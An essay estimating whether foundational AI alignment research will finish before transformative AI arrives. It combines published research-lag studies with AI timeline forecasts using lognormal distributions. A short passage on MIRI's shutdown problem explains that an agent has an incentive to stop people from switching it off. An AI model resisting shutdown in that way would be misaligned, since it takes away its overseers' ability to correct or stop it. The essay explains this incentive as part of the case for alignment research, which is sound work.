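# Will foundational alignment research pay off in time? Combining research lags with AI timeline forecasts

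## The question and the ideas it needs

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Much of it involves training, testing and correcting particular models. Foundational alignment research studies the underlying concepts and theory, such as what it would mean for a machine to have a goal about the outside world or to accept correction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, did much of this foundational work in the 2010s, when its researchers thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away.

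Theory often takes a decade or two to find a practical use, and sometimes far longer. Most theory is still useful if its application comes late, but alignment theory has a deadline because it is meant to influence transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of technological progress or by being able to take over if misaligned. The value of a line of alignment research that began in 2015 depends heavily on whether it finishes before transformative AI arrives, and both dates are uncertain.

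### Comparing two uncertain dates

Comparing a single best guess for each date can be badly misleading. Suppose the research will pay off in 2030, 2032 or 2075, with equal chances, and transformative AI will arrive in 2029, 2040 or 2055, also with equal chances. The median, the middle value with as much probability before it as after it, is 2032 for the research and 2040 for AI, so the research appears to pay off eight years before AI arrives. But if the two dates are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations, and the research pays off first in only four of them.

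| Research pays off | AI arrives 2029 | AI arrives 2040 | AI arrives 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | late | in time | in time |
| 2032 | late | in time | in time |
| 2075 | late | late | late |

The research finishes in time in four of the nine cases, or 44%, so it is more likely to be late than not. With the same medians but less uncertainty, the research might finish in 2031, 2032 or 2033, and AI might arrive in 2039, 2040 or 2041. The research would then be in time in all nine cases.

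Real forecasts cover a continuous range of years, and a few statistical terms help in reading them. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for when AI will at least match top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Kokotajlo's median is 2030. His 10th percentile, the date by which he gives a 10% chance of arrival, is 2027, and his 90th percentile is sometime after 2050. The range between those percentiles is his 80% interval, and he gives a 20% chance that the true date falls outside it.

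The interval extends about three years before the median and more than twenty years after it. Statisticians call this shape right-skewed because the long tail is on the right of the graph, among the late dates. The peak of such a curve can be misleading. Kokotajlo's single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Waiting times, including the time research takes, are naturally skewed this way because they can't be negative but have no fixed upper limit.

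Cumulative probability is the total chance that an event happens by a given date. Ord split Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The cumulative probabilities are therefore 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. On these figures, a research result that will be ready in January 2033 has a 37% chance of being in time, because there is a 63% chance that the AI will already have arrived. If the finishing date is also uncertain, the chance of being in time is the average of the chances for each possible finishing date, weighted by how likely that date is.

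The lag, L, is the number of years from the start of a line of research to its payoff. The deadline, T, is the number of years from the same start to the last moment at which a payoff can still affect transformative AI. That moment may come before the AI arrives, since engineers need time to build an idea in. The on-time probability is the chance that the payoff comes before the deadline. Some research would never pay off, so the calculation also needs the eventual success share, q, which is the fraction of research lines that would pay off given unlimited time.

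### What the theorists were trying to do

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Agent foundations is the theory of how a perfectly rational machine would model the world it is part of, make decisions, handle uncertainty about mathematics and trust a successor cleverer than itself. They chose problems that researchers could make some progress on immediately, that ordinary AI research was likely to neglect, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI.

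One of these problems is how to give a machine a goal about the physical world. In MIRI's 2015 account of its approach, Soares illustrated it with the task of programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write that program, even with unlimited computing power. Theorists did know, in principle, how to make such a machine maximise a score. It would try every possible program as a hypothesis about its surroundings, keep those that fit its observations, and take whatever actions they predicted would score highest. But each hypothesis yields only predictions, and the machine has no way to identify the carbon atoms in it, so it cannot count diamonds. The machine also needs a way to keep the same goal when its model of physics changes, such as when it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

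The shutdown problem is to design preferences under which an agent switches itself off when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. An agent that wants to stack red blocks will stack fewer if it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If it gets a large reward for shutting down, it has a reason to press the button itself. Soares and Fallenstein described one partial solution, Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference", but did not find it fully satisfactory.

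Soares and Fallenstein wanted both a precise statement of the problem a system is meant to solve and an explanation of why a given practical system solves it. Theorists could start on the statement right away, but the explanation had to wait until someone built smarter-than-human systems. A long lag before practical use was therefore to be expected. Part of it was built into the plan and depended on progress in AI, so L and T are more closely related than the dates in the table above. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant, but judged that making no preparations was the larger risk.

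Their favourite precedent was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations. The full tree is far too large to search, but computer chess came to rely on trees and backtracking. MIRI's 2015 account puts the gap between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, at forty-six years. Soares also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church's work on computation and Andrey Kolmogorov's on probability as evidence that people can, with enough effort, lay theoretical foundations decades before they are needed.

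The gaps in these examples vary considerably. Turing's paper on computable numbers appeared in 1936 and the first stored-program computers ran in 1948 and 1949, a gap closer to one decade than to several. Soares also picked his cases knowing that they had succeeded, so they are good evidence that foundational work can pay off but don't show how often it does. Estimating that frequency, q, would require including the forgotten attempts.

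### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, had offered a more general picture in a November 2013 MIRI blog post, *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. His leading example is causation. For centuries philosophers asked how people can learn what causes what, and some thought only experiments could settle it. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that observational data alone are sometimes enough. Engineers then wrote software that infers causal relations from a data set in seconds.

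Muehlhauser placed each part of the alignment problem somewhere along this path. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, an idealised method for predicting any computable sequence, had become mathematics in the 1960s, but by 2013 engineers had built only approximations for very limited uses. Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality", on which sufficiently similar reasoners cooperate because each expects the others to think alike, had mostly become mathematics, with a little engineering done. Two pieces of the problem of stable self-modification had toy models. Peter de Blanc worked on the first in 2011, studying what happens to an agent's goals when its picture of the world changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Marcello Herreshoff worked on the second in 2013, studying how an agent can trust a rewritten version of itself.

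The difficulty in that last case comes from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. A consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove the general statement that everything it proves is true. A machine that relies on such a system therefore cannot fully verify a successor that relies on the same one. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle.

Muehlhauser thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering and much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. If he was right, most of the delay comes early, and any measured lag depends on the starting point chosen. Causal inference took centuries if counted from the first philosophers, but a few years if counted from Pearl's mathematics. Much of MIRI's agenda in the 2010s was still philosophical, which is a reason for caution about applying lags from fields whose problems already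 had a precise form. Muehlhauser quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of this kind of philosophical work as "philosophy with a deadline".

### The argument about waiting

People already disagreed about whether to start early at all. On 27 October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three sceptics of MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford and now head of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements, which all five had approved.

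Karnofsky thought the problem was so hard that people should leave it until more advanced AI could help, perhaps making it easier by orders of magnitude. He wanted researchers to work by experimenting on a real system, and he considered pure theory in 2013 a poor substitute. Yudkowsky answered that AI development might be faster and harder to control than anyone would like. There might be no time left to use the tools once they were good, and AI able to help might not itself be safe. Karnofsky's plan needs a period when AI is good enough to help but not yet too powerful to correct, and the two disagreed about how far anyone could count on one.

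MIRI's edited transcript also gives a rough sense of the time Yudkowsky had in mind, since he mentioned thirty years three times. He said he had never had much hope of approaching some random AI project thirty years later and handing over results that would make it safe. He expected that in thirty years there would still be nobody working on a particular problem about specifying goals. He was also willing to discuss whether a "watershed event" in thirty years might make academics take the danger seriously. He made these remarks in passing and offered none of them as a forecast, but they suggest he was thinking of a time around the early 2040s.

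Another exchange comes close to the reasoning behind the on-time probability. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI that only answered questions and had no goals of its own would take fifty more years to develop than the aligned AI MIRI wanted to build. Amodei suggested that Yudkowsky was ruling out the design because something easier would happen first, not because it was impossible, and Yudkowsky more or less agreed. He also said that MIRI worked on the Löbian obstacle because it was well defined enough for other people to work on, and that it might never come up in the AI that someone actually built.

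### Two standards of payoff

"Payoff" can have a lenient or a strict sense. In the lenient sense, a line of research pays off when someone first uses one of its results to build or check a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable of its day. In the strict sense, it pays off only when its results are enough to make transformative AI safe. Below, "payoff" has the lenient sense unless otherwise stated.

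The choice can change a lag by decades. Programs that searched Shannon's trees were playing simple forms of chess before the end of the 1950s, within ten years of his paper, but none beat the world champion until the 1990s. MIRI's researchers cared about the strict standard. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it is not enough for a system to seem aligned, and that its builders need a formal understanding of why their confidence is justified. Yudkowsky expected that specifying the right goal would be about a tenth of the work, and that the rest would be building an AI in which that goal survived self-improvement. One useful theorem in one company's test suite would meet the lenient standard but fall far short of the strict one. Since a result has to be used before it can make anything safe, the chance of meeting the strict standard in time can be no higher than the chance of meeting the lenient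 one.

### What others have already calculated

The worry that foundational research will take effect too late is familiar. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a short 2025 post, starts from it, and by then MIRI had turned towards policy, a change it announced in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Parts of the arithmetic have also been published. In his Forethought essay, Ord considers a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He lists foundational research among the kinds of work that take a long time to have an effect, but his example uses a single fixed lag.

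*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* is more closely related to this question. The essay estimates how fast donors should spend, given uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive and how much safety research is needed to avoid disaster. It models both quantities with lognormal distributions, which are right-skewed curves in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The recommended spending rate peaks at roughly 3% of donors' capital a year if the median AI date is around 2050, and rises to 5% if the median is only a decade away. However, the model assumes that money turns into research instantly, so it includes no lag. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) weighs how likely each timeline is against how much good people could do in it.

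Historians and economists of science have measured research lags, and forecasters have published probability distributions for AI timelines, but nobody seems to have combined the two for alignment research. The combined percentages in the following sections are therefore illustrations, calculated from published lags and forecasts and from stated assumptions. Readers who prefer other assumptions can repeat the calculations with those instead.

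## What studies of research lags measured

Historians and economists have published estimates of research lags ranging from four years to forty or more, partly because fields differ and partly because the researchers measured different intervals. Some measured from a paper's publication to its citation in a patent. Others measured from a laboratory test to the point when the finished product had reached a large share of its eventual market. Hardly anyone has measured exactly L, the time from the start of a line of research to its first use, so most published figures leave out part of L or include years that come after it.

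Most of the studies also begin with a success and look backwards, so, like MIRI's historical examples, they provide no estimate of q.

### From a paper to a patent

Patents make lags easy to measure because they are dated and cite earlier work, including scientific papers. Applicants cite some of these papers, and patent examiners add others when they check whether the invention is new. Subtracting the paper's year from the patent's year gives a lag, and a computer can do this for millions of pairs.

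Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones did the largest exercise of this kind in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), which linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research papers. Many papers influence technology without any patent citing them, because later papers carry their results forward. Ahmadpoor and Jones therefore defined a citation distance, D, which is the number of links in the shortest chain of citations between a paper and a patent. The procedure for papers goes like this:

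1. Find every paper that at least one patent cites. These papers have D = 1.
2. Among the remaining papers, find those that at least one D = 1 paper cites. These have D = 2.
3. Repeat the step for D = 3, D = 4 and so on. If no patent cites a paper p directly, then D(p) = 1 + min D(q), where q runs over all the papers that cite p.
4. If no chain of citations leads from a paper to a patent, the paper has no distance.

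Suppose a theorem appears in 1990. A 1996 paper on algorithms cites the theorem, a 2001 paper on signal processing cites the algorithms paper, and a 2008 patent cites the signal-processing paper. The signal-processing paper has D = 1, the algorithms paper has D = 2 and the theorem has D = 3, with a delay of eighteen years between the theorem and the patent. If another patent had cited the theorem directly, the theorem would have D = 1, even if most of its influence had come through the longer chain.

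The mean delay was 6.66 years for papers at D = 1 and 19.62 years at D = 6. The five extra links add about 13 years, or 2.6 years per link. If the final step into a patent takes about as long at every distance, most of the delay for distant papers comes from the time ideas take to move from one paper to the next.

The short delay at D = 1 applies only to papers that patents cite directly. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that these are about 10% of papers, according to the literature review in the European Research Council's *Assessing the Influence ERC funded Research Patented Inventions* (2023). The sciences closest to patents include nanotechnology, materials science and computer science, and artificial intelligence is among the technologies whose patents are closest to science. According to the review, citations are also an imperfect sign of influence, because examiners may add a paper for legal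 reasons when the inventor has never read it, and inventors don't always report what inspired them.

Medical researchers have a similar measure. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* counts the "generations" of citations between a paper and the nearest article on human medicine. The count gives only a lower bound on the time to a treatment, since doctors may never use a result even if it is linked to a human study.

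The European Research Council, which funds basic research in Europe, applied the direct method to its own grants. Its analysts found 172,683 publications from 6,671 projects, then found 34,513 patent applications that cited those publications. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reported that the average time from paper to citing application was 3.7 years, though for some papers it was ten or even twelve.

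That average is almost certainly too low for the full lag. The council began funding projects in 2007, so the oldest papers were only about fifteen years old when the report came out, and the data could not yet include a paper first cited in a patent thirty years after publication. Comparing the two funding programmes in the sample shows how much the cut-off matters. Of the 34,513 patent applications, 32,728 cited work from the older programme, which ran until 2013. The analysts expected many more citations of the newer programme's papers in the following years.

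Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020), in *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, studied energy patent applications filed from 1970 to 2015. In clean energy, the mean time from a paper to a patent application citing it rose from about five years in the 1980s to about eight in the most recent decade studied. For "dirty" energy technologies, it was about eleven years in that decade. Perrons and colleagues suggested that clean technologies may rely more on recent science.

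The rise to eight years doesn't necessarily mean engineers became slower to use new science. Perrons and colleagues thought better search tools had probably helped examiners find more papers to cite, and if those tools also turn up older papers, the average age goes up. The researchers also gave every pair of patent and paper equal weight. If three patents cite the same paper after 3, 8 and 13 years, those lags average eight years, although the first citation came after three.

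Perrons and colleagues divided innovation into three overlapping processes: producing knowledge, turning it into a working device, and making the device fit for the market. The lag they measured covers only the second. If a research group needs five years to produce its first paper, a patent follows eight years later, and a company takes another five years to build the product, then L is eighteen years, but the lag measured from patent data is eight.

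### Medicine and the seventeen-year figure

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that had measured delays in health research. Several reported a delay of seventeen years, which is how long people often say medical research takes to reach patients, but they measured different intervals.

Balas and Boren (2000) measured the time from original research to use in practice by adding up other people's estimates for the separate stages. One of those estimates was a range of 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculated that including the full range gives a total of 17 to 23 years. A team that included Grant studied five advances in the care of newborn babies and traced the papers behind them through four generations of citations. The chain of papers spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, a substance that helps premature babies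 breathe, 21 years for intravenous feeding, and 17 years for each of the other three. These figures cover only the time between publications, not the time between the last paper and its use on a ward. In Wratschko's 2009 book on the pharmaceutical industry, the time from drug discovery to sale averages 12 years, with 17 years at the upper end of the range.

Morris and colleagues wondered whether the studies' agreement on about seventeen years was a coincidence. They suggested that it might arise partly because citation indexes, other records and people's memories don't go back far enough to capture longer lags. But the figure isn't arbitrary. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* points out that the studies that found it include a group that all measured the time from the start of research to some form of clinical adoption, across a broad range of treatments.

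The choice affects estimates of the return on research. Two of the three reviewers had helped estimate the economic return on British research into heart disease. From health benefits alone, the estimated return was 9% a year with a lag of seventeen years, 13% with a lag of ten and 6% with a lag of twenty-five.

The other studies in the review measured very different stretches of the process. American drugs took an average of about eight years to go from the start of clinical testing to approval. Cockburn and Henderson found an average of 28 years, with a range of 11 to 67, between the science that made each drug they studied possible and the drug's arrival on the market. Comroe and Dripps counted 306 years from the first publication relevant to the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to the clinical advance.

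One study in the review that went beyond medicine, by Edwin Mansfield (1991), found an average of seven years between academic research and the sale of manufactured products that relied on it. Mansfield asked companies only about academic research from the previous fifteen years, so his method could not detect longer lags. This limits the figure's use as a guide to L, although its end point is close to first use.

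Doctors can also use a treatment before there is evidence for it. For 25 years, they gave patients lidocaine to prevent irregular heartbeats with no evidence that it worked. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence supported them. A lag that ends with an official guideline can therefore be longer than the time to first use, or much shorter than the time to good use.

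#### Working back from famous treatments

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) selected treatments for which at least one study claiming a benefit, published between 1990 and 2004, had more than 1,000 citations. They dated each treatment's first description to the earliest paper on making or isolating the substance, or to the earliest patent if that came first. The median lag from first description to first highly cited study was 24 years, according to Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. A quarter of the lags were 14 years or less and a quarter were 44 years or more.

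The median lag rose to 27 years, with quartiles of 21 and 50, when the team counted from the first description of any substance in the same class. Drug developers often do their early work on one member of a class and end up using another, so this starting point may better account for the original research.

The 24-year figure also combines treatments that held up with treatments whose claimed benefits were contradicted by later studies or found to be much smaller. The median lag was about 17 years for the treatments that held up and 44 years for the others. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues explained that substances such as vitamin E had been available for decades before anyone claimed implausibly large benefits for them. The treatments that held up are a better guide to real payoffs, and their lags still ranged from 4 to 50 years.

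*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), an earlier study by members of the team, worked in the other direction. It followed 101 promising findings published between 1979 and 1983 until October 2002, when only five had led to a licensed treatment. Findings that had not reached a published human study within ten to twelve years were unlikely to do so later. Findings with an industry author on the original paper reached clinical testing about eight times as fast, although the uncertainty was large, from three to nineteen times. Some of that difference may be selection, since companies presumably join the projects closest to a product.

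#### Timing each stage

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take*, reconstructed seven cases in heart disease and mental health from papers, interviews and court records of patent disputes. They measured the time from "discovery" to the start of a concerted national effort to introduce the intervention in the UK. They defined discovery as the moment when researchers had a clear intervention and had selected it for testing.

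| Intervention | Years from discovery to first research on people | Years from discovery to UK roll-out |
|---|---|---|
| Early intervention services for schizophrenia | 6 | 18 |
| Olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug | 4 | 20 |
| Amlodipine, a heart and blood-pressure drug | 3 | 23 |
| Screening for swelling of the abdominal aorta | 0 | 26 |
| Link between smoking and ill health, to a ban on television advertising | 12 | 26 |
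| Evidence on passive smoking, to widespread smoking bans | 14 | 39 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | 48 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | 49 |
| Link between smoking and ill health, to a wider advertising ban | 12 | 54 |

The median of the nine intervals is 26 years. The two rows on smoking and ill health start from the same research, but one ends at the television ban, 26 years later, and the other at the wider ban, 54 years later. Both intervals are valid, but only the shorter one ends near the first use of the evidence in policy.

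Much of the lag came after testing began. Amlodipine reached its first large trials six years after discovery. Its first research review came ten years later, and its first policy statement seven years after that. Mistakes at this stage can injure patients, and Hanney and colleagues stressed that testing takes time for good reason. Their seven cases aren't a random sample, since they looked for important British research with good records, and they warned against generalising from so few.

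They also admitted that any starting point is somewhat arbitrary. Olanzapine took 20 years from discovery, as they defined it, but 28 years from the early research to a recommendation from the UK's guideline body. The lag for COVID-19 vaccines depends even more on the starting point. Regulators authorised the first RNA vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, but fifteen years after Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published the method of modifying RNA that the vaccines relied on, in 2005.

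### Energy and consumer technologies

Climate policy raises a question similar to the one about alignment, because new energy technologies must arrive in time to reduce emissions. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) studied thirteen technologies, including solar panels, nuclear power, LED lights, mobile phones and cars. They measured the time from the first laboratory test of a prototype until the number in use, or the installed generating capacity, reached 20% of its highest level. They acknowledged that a threshold of 15% or 50% would have been just as defensible.

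The median was 32 years, ranging from 20 years for the flat-screen LCD television to 69 for the car. The four ways of generating electricity had a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the nine other products. Power stations last for decades, so their owners replace them slowly, and new designs also take time to scale up to full size.

Gross and colleagues also divided the time into two stages, before and after the technology first went on sale or first supplied the grid. This earlier date is much closer to a payoff in the lenient sense. The median time from invention to market was 18 years, ranging from 5 years for LCD televisions and compact fluorescent bulbs to 37 for grid-connected solar power. The median time from market to widespread use was also 18 years. The two medians don't add up to the overall median of 32 years, because a technology that is slow in one stage may be quick in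 the other. Adding typical times for separate stages, as Balas and Boren did in medicine, can therefore give the wrong total.

The research lag for solar power depends on which use is counted. Bell Laboratories made its silicon solar cell in 1954 and was using a solar module to power telephone lines in Georgia a year later. The lag is one year to that first use and 37 years to the first commercial supply to the grid. Counting from the basic science would add about 75 years to both figures, because physicists had established the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the late 1870s.

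Sometimes the delay has little to do with research. After Britain ended a fifteen-year moratorium on gas-fired power, combined-cycle gas turbines came into wide use within five years.

Newer technologies in the sample seemed to spread faster, but the method may exaggerate the change. A product that is still growing hasn't reached its peak, so measuring it against its highest level so far makes it appear to reach 20% sooner. Gross and colleagues also left out technologies that failed, partly because good data were hard to find. Their figures describe how long successful technologies took, so they aren't evidence that a particular new technology will succeed in 32 years.

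### From research spending to productivity

Studies of individual inventions miss research whose effects are too diffuse to trace. Agricultural economists have another method, which compares the money spent on research in past years with the productivity of farms today. Healthcare Economist's *How does one measure the value of R&D* (2013) sets out the version that Julian Alston and colleagues used in 2011. They treat past research as a stock of knowledge:

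K(t) = Σ b(k) × R(t − k), summed from k = 0 to the longest lag allowed

Here R(t − k) is the research spending k years before year t, and b(k) is its weight. The weights add up to one. If b(24) is 0.05, then $100 million spent 24 years ago adds $5 million to today's stock. Alston and colleagues gave the weights the shape of a gamma distribution, another right-skewed curve. The formula also allows for an initial gestation period, when the spending has no effect. The economists then test which set of weights best explains changes in productivity.

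In the 2011 estimates, the weights peaked about 24 years after the spending and spanned 50 years. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) used long-run data on US agriculture to compare the 50-year gamma curve with the models that economists usually apply to industrial research and economic growth. They rejected the usual models on theoretical and statistical grounds. With the gamma curve, a 1% increase in the stock of knowledge goes with a 0.21% increase in farm productivity, and an extra dollar of research brings about eighteen dollars in benefits.

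Farmers start using the results of research well before the peak at 24 years. Some plant a new crop variety early, many more follow, and productivity gains grow with the area planted. The lag is also measured from when the money is spent, so it includes the years of research before a publication, which patent studies omit. Wang and colleagues tested the models only on agriculture, so their results don't establish the lags in other industries.

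The economist James Adams used a related method for basic science in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (1990). He counted academic papers in each scientific field and matched them to American manufacturing industries according to the scientists each industry employed. The effect on an industry's productivity appeared after roughly 20 years, or about 30 when the knowledge had to spill over from other industries. As in agriculture, the lag ends when a whole industry has measurably changed, and a few firms must have used the science long before that.

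### Waiting after an invention becomes possible

Technologies can also be late because nobody thinks of them. In 2026 the writer Brian Potter tried to measure how long inventions took to appear once the technologies they depended on were in place. He used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate when each of 166 inventions could first have been made. For 107 of them, or 64%, the "earliest plausible" date was no more than 50 years before the actual one, according to results quoted by (Roughly) Daily.

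Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) concluded that people usually invent useful technologies quite quickly once they can. The aeroplane, for instance, had to wait for an engine powerful enough for its weight. Randomised clinical trials, however, could have come much earlier, according to the post. Whether the general pattern counts as quick depends on the timescale. More than a third of the inventions took over fifty years, which is longer than nearly all the typical lags in this section. The dates are also a model's judgements about what people could have done, which are harder to check than the date of a patent.

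Potter's interval ends with the invention, roughly where Gross and colleagues start counting, so it mostly comes before L. It still helps distinguish delays that happen because users are slow to notice research from delays that happen because something else the research needs doesn't exist yet. MIRI's theorists expected the second kind, since they would have to wait for practical systems. That delay gets shorter when other fields supply the missing pieces faster.

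### The lags side by side

The table lists the main results, ordered roughly by what each study counted as the end of the lag. Means and medians aren't interchangeable here, since a few very slow cases can pull the mean well above the median.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical lag | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potter | Invention becomes plausible | Invention appears | 50 years or less in 64% of cases | More than 50 years in 36% |
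| European Research Council | Paper | Patent application citing it | Mean 3.7 years | Some papers 10 to 12 years |
| Ahmadpoor and Jones, D = 1 | Paper | Patent citing it | Mean 6.66 years | Mean rises with distance |
| Perrons and colleagues | Paper | Energy patent application citing it | Mean about 8 years for clean energy, 11 for dirty | Clean energy about 5 years in the 1980s |
| Ahmadpoor and Jones, D = 6 | Paper | Patent six citation links away | Mean 19.62 years | Mean falls with proximity |
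| Mansfield | Academic research | Product on sale | Mean 7 years | Research up to 15 years old only |
| Gross and colleagues, first stage | Laboratory test | Technology on the market | Median 18 years | 5 to 37 years |
| Cockburn and Henderson | Science that made a drug possible | Drug on the market | Mean 28 years | 11 to 67 years |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | First description of a treatment | First highly cited study of its benefits | Median 24 years | Middle half 14 to 44 years |
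| Hanney and colleagues | Intervention selected for testing | National roll-out in the UK | Median 26 years | 18 to 54 years |
| Gross and colleagues, both stages | Laboratory test | 20% of peak use | Median 32 years | 20 to 69 years |
| Adams | Academic papers | Higher productivity in an industry | About 20 years | About 30 years across industries |
| Alston and colleagues | Research spending | Largest effect on farm productivity | About 24 years | Effects spread over 50 years |

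## Turning lag studies into a probability distribution

A typical lag of 17 or 24 years doesn't show how often research pays off within five years or takes more than fifty. To compare lags with a range of possible AI dates, we need the cumulative distribution F(t), the fraction of eventual payoffs that come within t years.

Few lag studies publish enough data to draw F directly. Morris and colleagues found that health researchers seldom reported even a range alongside their averages. But a median and two quartiles are enough to estimate F if we assume the general shape of the curve, because a quarter of cases fall below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper one.

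### Fitting a lognormal by hand

The lognormal is a reasonable first choice because it is right-skewed, as waiting times typically are. It also suits delays that multiply. If each obstacle lengthens a project by some percentage, the logarithms of those effects add up, and sums of many independent effects tend towards a bell curve.

Two numbers fix the curve: the median, m, and the spread, σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the lags. The quartiles of a bell curve lie 0.6745 standard deviations either side of the middle, so they are 1.349 standard deviations apart. This gives

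σ = ln(upper quartile ÷ lower quartile) ÷ 1.349

where ln is the natural logarithm. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation*, developed a method for recovering standard deviations from published quartiles that also allows for sample size, but the simple version is accurate enough here.

The 2008 study of famous medical treatments by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues had a median lag of 24 years and quartiles of 14 and 44.

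1. Divide the upper quartile by the lower: 44 ÷ 14 = 3.14.
2. Take the natural logarithm: ln 3.14 = 1.145.
3. Divide by 1.349: σ = 0.85.

A lognormal with a median of 24 and σ of 0.85 has quartiles of 13.5 and 42.6, close to the real ones. The fit is worse when lags are measured from the first description of any substance in the same class. Those lags had a median of 27 and quartiles of 21 and 50, which gives σ = 0.64 and predicted quartiles of 17.5 and 41.7. The real lags are skewed even after taking logarithms, so the lognormal underestimates the long lags.

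Some studies instead report a mean and standard deviation, which give σ² = ln(1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)²). *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) found that human-computer interaction papers cited in patents were on average 10.5 years older than the patents, with a standard deviation of 6.8 years. A lognormal with that mean and standard deviation has σ = 0.59 and a median of 8.8 years.

### The baseline curve

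The remaining worked examples use a lognormal distribution with a median of 15 years and a σ of 0.8. Both numbers are judgements. Fifteen years lies between the typical gap from a paper to a patent that cites it directly and the typical lag to widespread use. The σ is close to the value for medical treatments and larger than the value for human-computer interaction.

The fraction of lags lasting t years or less is then

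F(t) = Φ(ln(t ÷ 15) ÷ 0.8)

where Φ gives the cumulative probabilities of the standard bell curve. For t = 20, ln(20 ÷ 15) is 0.288, dividing by 0.8 gives 0.36, and Φ(0.36) is 0.64. So 64% of successful research pays off within twenty years.

The 10th percentile is a little over 5 years, the quartiles are about 9 and 26 years, and the 90th percentile is 42 years. The mean is about 21 years, and about 7% of lags exceed 50 years. For a line of research that began in 2015 and will eventually pay off, the median payoff date is 2030, with a 10% chance of a payoff by mid-2020 and a 10% chance of one after about 2057.

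*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) recommends trying several shapes, because the choice can affect the estimated delay. The table compares the baseline with a Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the time until a part fails, and a log-logistic curve, which resembles the lognormal but has a heavier tail. All three have a median of 15 years and the same ratio between their quartiles.

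| Lag | Lognormal (baseline) | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years or less | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| 10 years or less | 31% | 32% | 30% |
| 20 years or less | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| 30 years or less | 81% | 85% | 80% |
| More than 50 years | 7% | 2% | 8% |
| More than 100 years | 0.9% | Almost 0% | 2% |

The curves differ by no more than five percentage points at ten, twenty and thirty years. The median matters much more than the shape of the curve. Raising the median from 15 to 24 years, with σ still at 0.8, would cut the fraction of lags that last twenty years or less from 64% to 41%. The shape matters mainly for very long lags, which lag studies are most likely to miss.

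### Lags that are still running

The cut-off that shortened the European Research Council's average affects any study of recent research. Suppose every research line in a field follows the baseline curve, and a study examines each one ten years after it began. Only 31% will have paid off, with a median lag of 6.6 years. After thirty years, the median among those that have paid off will be 12.3 years, still below the true median of 15.

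Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how long an infection takes to cause symptoms. If they find cases only once people fall ill, the people with the longest delays are missing from the data, which is called right truncation. Charniga and colleagues cite an estimate from early 2020 that put the average incubation period of COVID-19 at 3.49 days before correcting for truncation and 4.69 days after. The correction raised the estimated quarantine needed to catch 99% of cases from ten days to fourteen.

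Researchers can avoid the bias by starting with a full list of papers or projects and recording the lag for each unfinished one as, say, "more than ten years". Statisticians call such records right-censored, and standard methods such as the Kaplan–Meier estimate can use them. Suppose ten projects began fifteen years ago. Four succeeded after 3, 6, 9 and 12 years, and six have not yet succeeded. Dropping those six would give an average lag of 7.5 years, but the median for all ten must be more than fifteen.

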